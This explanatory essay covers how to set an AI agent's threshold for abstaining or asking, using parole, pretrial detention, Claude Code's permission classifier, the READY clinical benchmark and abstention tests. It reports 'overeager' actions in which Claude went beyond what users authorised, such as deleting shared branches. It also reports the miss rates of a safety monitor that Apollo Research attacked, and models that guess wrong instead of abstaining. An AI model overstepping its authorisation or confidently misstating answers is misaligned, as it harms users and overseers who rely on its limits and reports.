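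The same arithmetic applies to an example from Vickers and colleagues, in which 25 of 100 men have high-grade cancer. Using a new marker to select men for biopsy would avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies but miss 3 of the cancers, so the dividing line is 25/3, or about 8.3 unnecessary biopsies per missed cancer. A doctor who considers one missed cancer as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies should biopsy everyone, but the net benefit is only slightly higher, at 16.7 per 100 men compared with 16.4 using the marker.

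A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so readers can look up the net benefit at the threshold they prefer. The curves can be hard to read, and the 2019 guide mentions an epidemiologist who had found at most a couple of people able to explain them. A short table of errors and stops is probably enough for an agent's owner.

### Comparing results instead of naming a number

People may find it easier to choose between two sets of results than to say how many questions avoiding an error is worth. On day one, the errand agent could make 18 errors with 50 questions, 8 errors with 150 questions, or 3 errors with 400 questions. An owner who prefers the middle option to the first thinks avoiding an error is worth more than 10 questions. If they also prefer the middle option to the last, they think avoiding an error is worth fewer than 50 questions.

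Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, turned this idea into a search procedure. They assume that a person gives each kind of error a fixed weight, which the person may not be able to state. The person should then like the results more as the threshold rises to some point, and less as it rises further. The search starts with five evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, and the person compares the results of each neighbouring pair. The answers show which half of the range contains the preferred threshold, and the next round searches only that half.

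Each round halves the range, so greater precision takes few extra questions. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no other method based on such comparisons needs substantially fewer questions, and that occasional wrong answers have a limited effect on the result.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the procedure on ten people aged 25 to 28. They showed each person pairs of imaginary cancer tests, with the results for 100 patients drawn as flow charts and bar charts, and asked which test they would rather have their doctor use. The search stopped when the range was less than 0.05 wide, which takes five rounds of four comparisons.

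Afterwards, all ten could say which error was worse, but none was fully confident about how many times worse it was. Their choices implied that six people treated a missed cancer as 6 or 7 times as bad as a false alarm, two as about twice as bad, and two as 31 times as bad.

Ali and colleagues then gave each person 15 more comparisons without saying that the search was over. The inferred weights predicted 73% to 100% of each person's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten people. Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare this with, and some pairs may have been so far apart that almost any weights would have predicted the choice. Still, people who couldn't name a ratio chose fairly consistently, which is some evidence that they had one.

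The search is too coarse for serious errors. For the two people at 31, the final range of thresholds was about 1.6% to 4.7%, so their true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 63. If an owner thinks an error is as bad as 1,000 questions, the right threshold is about 0.1%, which this search can't distinguish from 1%. A designer could fix this by searching over the number of questions that are as bad as one error, for example by doubling it each time.

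### A price for missing a murderer

People have long weighed punishing the innocent against letting the guilty escape in criminal justice, and their ratios differ enormously. Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* quotes the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred. Otto von Bismarck supposedly thought it better for ten innocent men to suffer than for one guilty man to escape, a ratio that differs from Franklin's by a factor of a thousand.

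Philadelphia's probation and parole department is one of the few institutions that have put such a ratio into software and published the results. In 2005, it asked researchers to forecast which of the people it supervised would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. A typical officer supervised 150 to 200 people, and the department wanted to give extra attention to the most dangerous.

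Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, obtained the ratio through several conversations with the department's officials. The officials thought that missing a future killer would be a very serious error. Wrongly flagging somebody troubled them much less, since it would mainly mean paying for extra services that might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials roughly agreed that a miss was 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The people on probation and the residents of the most violent neighbourhoods might have given different answers.

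Berk and colleagues used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. To reflect the officials' ratio, they adjusted how many people with and without a murder charge each tree was trained on. After trial and error, the forecasts for the training group contained about 9.5 false alarms for every miss, which the researchers considered very close to the 10 to 1 target. Ratios from 7 to 1 to 12 to 1 changed the results too little for the officials to object.

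However, having 10 false alarms for every miss does not mean that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Readers can check the difference using the published results for a separate group of 33,190 people.

| | Misses | False alarms | Total loss if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 345 | 0 | 3,450 |
| Follow the forecasts | 198 | 2,193 | 4,173 |

The forecasts identified 147 of the people who were later charged and produced 2,193 false alarms, so using them makes sense only if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The officials had put that ratio at 10, which the system did not apply, and at that ratio flagging nobody would have been better. The department may still have been right to use the forecasts. If the extra services helped the people wrongly flagged, a false alarm did less harm than the officials had assumed and the true ratio was above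 10.

An outsider can find this discrepancy only because Berk and colleagues published the number of each kind of error. They argue that a statistical forecast has a democratic advantage over an official's private judgement because it is "transparent and debatable". For example, removing race from the model would have increased forecasting error by 2%, and they thought the city's citizens or leaders could reasonably accept that increase to make the process more legitimate.

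A ratio chosen for one decision may not suit another. According to the Office of Justice Programs, the same department used a ratio of 2.6 to 1 for a tool that sorted probationers by their risk of committing a serious crime. Most serious crimes are less terrible than murder, so the two figures may be consistent. Similarly, the owner of the errand agent shouldn't reuse the weight set for lost drafts when the agent starts making payments.

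### A day in jail or a burglary

Courts in the United States can hold accused people in jail before trial to prevent them from committing crimes. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked how dangerous someone would have to be for detention to prevent more harm than it causes. To answer this, they needed to know how much time in jail does as much harm as a given crime.

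Stevenson explains the survey in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast episode from the University of Virginia School of Law. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, spending a month in jail and being burgled. If they chose jail, the next question offered a longer stay. After a few choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They did the same for robbery and serious assault.

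The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as a serious assault. A month in jail would therefore have to prevent about 30 burglaries, 10 robberies or one serious assault to make up for its harm. Only 2.5% of the people whom one widely used tool placed in its highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence, so by the median respondent's values the harm would be about 40 times the benefit.

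Stevenson and Mayson found very similar results across race, gender and social class. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, they add that almost a third of respondents had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and that another third had similar experience of crime. The medians in both groups were almost identical to the overall ones. But people within a group can still disagree widely, as the ten people in the cancer study did, and using the median as the single value for everyone overrules those far from it.

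The wording of the questions may matter more than who answers them. Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Stevenson argues that if the question had been about sending "George" to jail to spare "Maria" a burglary, people would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about his suffering. The survey also didn't measure the harms in money, because the amount people would pay to avoid a harm depends on their wealth. If everyone's first choice involves a month in jail, their later answers may stay too close to a month. A researcher can test for this by starting some people at a day and others at a year.

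Other work gives the method some support. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used a similar survey to study whether punishments are proportionate, and their early results suggest that sentences for some crimes are routinely far too harsh for the harm done. Stevenson and Mayson designed and ran their first study before they learned of this work.

This method fails for the worst harms, however. Stevenson and Mayson left out murder, rape and domestic violence. According to a summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, almost anyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so the answer gives no useful exchange rate. The errand agent's owner would have the same trouble saying how many questions they would answer to save the company from bankruptcy. A cap on severe errors may be easier to justify than an exchange rate obtained this way.

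### Who pays for each mistake

Stevenson and Mayson think that American courts detain so many people largely because officials give the suffering of detainees less weight than that of possible victims. Judges also see mistaken releases much more clearly than mistaken detentions, because nobody ever finds out that a detained person would have done nothing. A judge who releases somebody who commits a serious crime may face bad press or even lose their job. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes the same pressure on parole boards after officials underestimated how dangerous a man was and he killed four people.

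The people who set an agent's threshold may be biased toward making it abstain too often or too rarely. An engineer who would be blamed for a wiped database may make the agent ask about everything, while a company that loses customers whenever its product interrupts them may let it act too freely. If they weigh errors and interruptions only by what they themselves stand to lose, they ignore the effects on everyone else.

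Suppose a bad trade costs the customer $40 and the trading platform $2 in complaint handling. A question costs the customer $1 of attention and the platform 50 cents in delayed fees. The customer's threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the platform's is 0.5/2, or 25%. Their combined costs give a threshold of 1.5/42, or about 3.6%.

If the agent's trades have the same risks as the errand agent's actions on day one, the agent defers 150 trades under either the customer's threshold or the combined one, but only 50 under the platform's. The platform's threshold therefore leads to 10 more bad trades and 100 fewer questions. Customers lose $300 overall, and the platform gains $30.

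Adding up the costs like this counts a dollar the same whoever loses it, which some customers might dispute. A $40 loss matters much more to somebody with $200 in savings than to a large company. But even a rough total shows when one side gains a little at great expense to the other, which neither side's own threshold would reveal.

### Challenging a decision and challenging a threshold

A person can object to a decision because the agent got the facts wrong. For example, a supplier might show that the agent held back a payment because it mistook two different invoices for duplicates. A person can also accept the agent's estimate of the risk but object to the threshold. If the agent holds back every payment with at least a 1% chance of being a duplicate, a supplier might argue that this delays too many payments. Correcting the record of one invoice wouldn't resolve that complaint.

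The law often deals with individual decisions without setting the threshold for abstaining. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people affected by certain fully automated decisions the right to contest them and have a person review them. It doesn't expressly require a company to publish how much weight it gave to errors when it set its threshold.

American law on pretrial detention has a similar gap. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention when the government's interest in public safety outweighs a person's interest in liberty, but it didn't specify how great the danger had to be. Stevenson and Mayson know of no statute or court that has set this threshold as a numerical probability of harm over a definite period. They want the law to state what kind of harm, at what probability and over what period, justifies detention. Defence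 lawyers could then argue that a client's risk is below the threshold, and voters could argue for a different threshold.

A company could publish a similar standard for its agent, such as "asks before any payment with more than a 2% chance of being wrong". But critics would also need to know what difference another threshold would make, so the company would have to publish the number of errors and questions at the current threshold, a stricter one and a looser one. From those figures, people could work out how many extra questions the company accepts to prevent one error. They could also see whether a disagreement matters, as with checks A and B.

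Publishing an exact threshold can help people get around it. A fraudster who knows that the agent pays any invoice below $500 without asking will send one for $499. A company could reasonably keep some details of its checks private but let an independent auditor see them. It has less reason to hide how it weighs errors against questions, because knowing that it treats one error as being as bad as 20 questions doesn't help anyone forge an invoice.

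### Is an error rate more neutral?

Supporters of a target error rate can argue that it avoids much of this trouble, because an auditor can check it by counting errors, regardless of how bad anyone thinks a mistake is. The Philadelphia officials' figure of 10, by contrast, was a rough answer given under pressure, and presenting such an answer as a precise number can make it seem more scientific than it is.

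Critics reply that a target still contains a value judgement, but one that fewer people will notice. For example, Berk and colleagues first tried logistic regression, a standard statistical method, without giving extra weight to misses. Its overall error rate on the 30,000 people in the training group was only 1%, compared with 7% for the random forest, but it flagged just two people and missed 321 of the 322 who were charged. Counting every error equally is a value judgement because it treats missing a murderer as no worse than supervising somebody unnecessarily.

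Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. Berk and colleagues counted attempted murders along with completed ones, because whether a shooting victim dies often depends on luck and medical care. They counted charges instead of convictions, partly because cases can collapse when witnesses are afraid to testify. These choices are sensible, but a defence lawyer might object that a charge doesn't prove guilt. A different definition would have changed the error rate even if the forecasts had stayed the same.

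The critics are right that a target can't remove the value judgement, because it always implies how many questions are worth asking to avoid one error. Its supporters are right that a target is easier for outsiders to check, which matters most when they distrust whoever judged how bad an error is. A company can keep that advantage and answer much of the criticism by publishing the implied number of questions next to the error rate. The errand agent met its 1% target on both days, but an owner who saw only that would not know that the implied number had fallen from 10 questions to 2.5.

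## What tested and deployed AI agents show

Every agent that sometimes abstains has a threshold, whether or not anyone chose it. Anthropic has not published a penalty for errors or a target rate for the permission check in Claude Code, its coding agent, but its test results are detailed enough to work out a penalty. READY, a procedure for approving business agents, starts from a target rate. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, penalizes wrong answers in its scoring. The models in the AgentAbstain tests had neither a penalty nor a target to follow.

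### The permission check in Claude Code

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and in its original default mode it asks the user before each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the requests, and many stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a second model decides whether an action may go ahead.

Many actions never reach this model. The software always allows Claude to read and search files, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the user can review them later. The model checks the rest, such as shell commands and web requests. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, and its prompt tells it to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it then checks that action again with careful reasoning. The prompts for the two stages differ only in their final instruction, which largely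 takes the place of a numerical threshold.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so a needless block typically leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops Claude and asks the user to step in.

### Working out the price

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. In one, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete them from the shared server. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones.

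Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. The table shows what would happen over 100,000 actions if one in 1,000 of the actions that reach the check were dangerous.

| Setting | Needless blocks | Dangerous actions missed | Needless blocks per extra dangerous action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 100 | – |
| Both stages | 400 | 17 | 4.8 |
| First stage alone | 8,492 | 6.6 | 778 |
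| Block everything | 99,900 | 0 | 13,850 |

Adding the second stage avoids about 8,090 needless blocks but lets through 10.4 more dangerous actions. Using both stages therefore makes sense only if letting a dangerous action through is worse than about 5 needless blocks (otherwise having no check would be better) but less bad than about 780. The upper limit falls to about 77 if one action in 100 is dangerous and rises to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is.

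If a retry takes ten seconds, 780 retries take about two hours of the agent's time. Losing a production database is much worse, so a company should prefer the first stage alone if it expects one action in 1,000 to be dangerous and most of those to be that serious. But some needless blocks do more harm than a retry. With the first stage alone, the agent would reach 20 needless blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, and the software would then interrupt the user. With both stages, reaching 20 would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

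These estimates are very rough. The test results don't show how common dangerous actions are, because Anthropic collected the 52 cases separately from the ordinary traffic. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The estimate of 780 depends on the five or six cases that the first stage would have stopped and the second let through. With three such cases, it would be about 1,400, and with eight, about 530.

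The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. An independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks found far more misses.

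### People approved most of the dangerous commands

A miss rate of 17% looks high compared with that of a person who reads every request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the check with what people actually do. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

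The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so adding a typical tester as a second check would have stopped few more. The testers also became less likely to stop dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

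Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when they have something to lose. Still, Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may pay more attention when a question is about the whole task, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

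Anthropic also rated the severity of harm in real sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file that the user can restore scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

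Anthropic used the scale to grade past sessions, not to set a separate threshold for each level. It does treat one kind of harm differently, by instructing the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. These hard denials work like a cap on severe errors, without assigning those errors a weight, but they still depend on recognising a leak. In the earlier tests, the two stages missed 5.7% of 1,000 simulated leaks.

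Developers can reduce misses by giving the checking model more information, as well as by changing the threshold. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the check, Anthropic gave the checking model more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The model's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### How a fallible reviewer changes Chow's threshold

Chow's rule treats d as the whole loss from abstaining. This is right when the agent falls back on a safe default, or when the person it asks always decides correctly. Suppose instead that the owner stops a share h of the bad actions they are asked about and approves the rest. Asking then has an expected loss of

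d + r(x) × (1 − h) × e,

because some errors still get through. This is less than r(x) × e, the expected loss from acting, only when

r(x) > d/(h × e).

The errand agent's threshold rises from 5% to about 37% if its owner stops 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers did. If the owner stops only 5%, the testers' rate after 50 or more requests, the threshold reaches 100% and asking is never worthwhile.

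The table applies the testers' rate to day one.

| The agent asks about | Questions | Errors that still happen | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 38 | 760 |
| the 50 actions at 40% | 50 | 35.3 | 756 |
| the 150 actions at 10% or more | 150 | 33.9 | 828 |

If the agent kept its 5% threshold, the owner would lose more than if the agent never asked for review. A perfect reviewer would have reduced the loss to 310.

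An owner can also reject good actions by mistake. If they reject a share f of good actions, and each mistaken rejection loses b, the threshold becomes (d + f × b)/(h × e + f × b). If an owner stops 80% of bad actions but also rejects 10% of good ones, losing 5 units each time, the mistaken rejections raise the threshold from 6.25% to 9.1%.

An error-rate target can hide the same problem. When the agent defers 150 actions on day one, its selective risk is 0.9%, below a 1% target. But 30 of the deferred actions would have been errors, and an owner who stops 13.6% of them lets 26 through. With the agent's own 8 errors, 3.4% of the day's 1,000 actions go wrong.

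Raising the threshold is the right response only if the agent must either act or ask an inattentive person. An agent that leaves a doubtful file alone doesn't need the owner to notice anything. The designer can also send the question to a better reviewer, such as a second model, or have the agent ask less often. If people pay less attention with every request, part of the loss from asking a question is that the owner will read the next one less carefully.

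### A target for the agent and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include reviewers' mistakes in the target. Their procedure, READY, defines reliability as

coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the reviewers.

The designer sets the lowest acceptable reliability, and READY searches for the cheapest policy that meets it. If every review costs the same, this is the policy with the fewest reviews.

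Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits of past patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. Cases below a confidence threshold went to review. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases, aiming for reliability 5 percentage points above the target as a safety margin. They then checked the threshold on the other half, where the 95% lower bound on reliability had to reach the target itself. The table shows six systems at a target of 76%.

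| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Reliability (lower bound) | Lowest reviewer accuracy that still meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% (81.1%) | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% (76.4%) | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | none |
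| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90% (90%) | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more reviews because its confidence was less useful for identifying wrong verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and none of them gave a usable threshold except by sending every case to review. GLM-5.2 narrowly beat the target on the second half of the cases, but not by enough to rule out luck. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the safety margin met the target on the second half, while 46% would have met it without the margin.

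The reliability figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed the deferred cases, which are probably harder than average. The testers who approved dangerous commands aren't a fair comparison, since a clinician would study the record instead of clicking a button. Even so, GPT-5.6-Luna would miss the target if reviewers were right 88% of the time, while Sonnet 5 would still meet it by a wide margin. Measuring reviewers' accuracy would therefore matter much more for GPT-5.6-Luna than for Sonnet 5.

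Reliability is also averaged over accepted and reviewed cases. Among verdicts accepted without review, about 16% of Sonnet 5's and about 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong. READY can add a limit on severe errors or CVaR, but this test counted every wrong verdict equally.

A threshold on stated confidence may work less well for longer tasks. In tests of up to 50 steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found overconfidence that appeared only late in a task, and averaging over all the steps hid it.

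### Thresholds that nobody set

A model given no penalties or error-rate target still has to decide when to abstain. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The reasons to abstain included missing details, contradictory instructions, broken tools and risks that appeared only during the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%. The average across all 17 models was 45.7%.

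The two leaders reached the same score in different ways. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have acted on and abstained on 65.4% of those it should have stopped on. Opus completed 76.5% and abstained on 79.0%.

Liu and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a model's judgement from its threshold. The theory treats the evidence for abstaining as a normally distributed score, with a higher average on tasks where the agent should abstain. The distance between the two averages, d′, measures how well the model tells the tasks apart. The criterion, c, measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the averages, and a positive c means that the model leans towards acting. A score at the threshold is e^(d′ × c) times as likely on a task where the agent should abstain as on one where it should act, and this number is the likelihood ratio.

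This lets us use each model's behaviour to calculate how many needless abstentions would have to be as bad as one wrong action for the model's cut-off to be the best one. The last two columns show the results.

| Model | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off | Price if half the tasks call for abstaining | Price if one in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 97 |
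| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 28 |

Half the tasks in the test called for abstaining, and at that rate Gemini 3 Flash's cut-off means it behaved as if a needless question were about 3.5 times as bad as a wrong action. In ordinary work, where reasons to abstain are rarer, the same cut-off would imply much more weight on wrong actions. Whatever the mix of tasks, Opus 4.7 gave wrong actions about 3.5 times as much weight as Gemini 3 Flash did. An owner who replaced one model with the other might not know that the threshold had changed.

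A few sentences in the prompt can move the threshold just as far. Liu and colleagues told three models to check each request for ambiguity and contradictions, to be careful with irreversible actions, and to refuse or ask if anything failed the check. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs, and its needless abstentions rose from 5.4% to 11.5%. Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, abstained on 40.7% of the tasks it should have done, and its score fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. Designers who adjust the threshold by rewording the prompt therefore have to test the wording on each model.

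### How often newer models guess

Newer models differ at least as much when they answer factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of 3,000 questions, measures how often a model that doesn't answer correctly gives a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

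Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right. On an earlier version of the test, whose figures aren't directly comparable, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this share was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

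A model may guess because it accepts a high risk of error or because it overestimates its chance of being right, so these rates don't measure thresholds alone. But with rates as far apart as 4% and 57%, two leading models could behave very differently under the same vague instruction to be careful.

The net score does penalize errors. It takes off one point for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues' scoring does at a 50% confidence target, so an error is twice as bad as an abstention when both are compared with a correct answer. With the errand agent's penalty of 19 points, Fable 5.2's score would be about −150, far below the zero it would get by always abstaining. Fable 5.2 might answer fewer questions if it were told about that penalty, but an owner can't assume that a model with the best net score is suitable for work where errors are so harmful.

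The penalty for an error relative to an abstention changes again in the firm's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of wrong guesses a weight of 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on half the rest, these weights make an error three times as bad as an abstention. If a model with Fable 5.2's results replaced one percentage point of abstentions with correct answers, this test's contribution to its overall score would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00, because wrong guesses would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.
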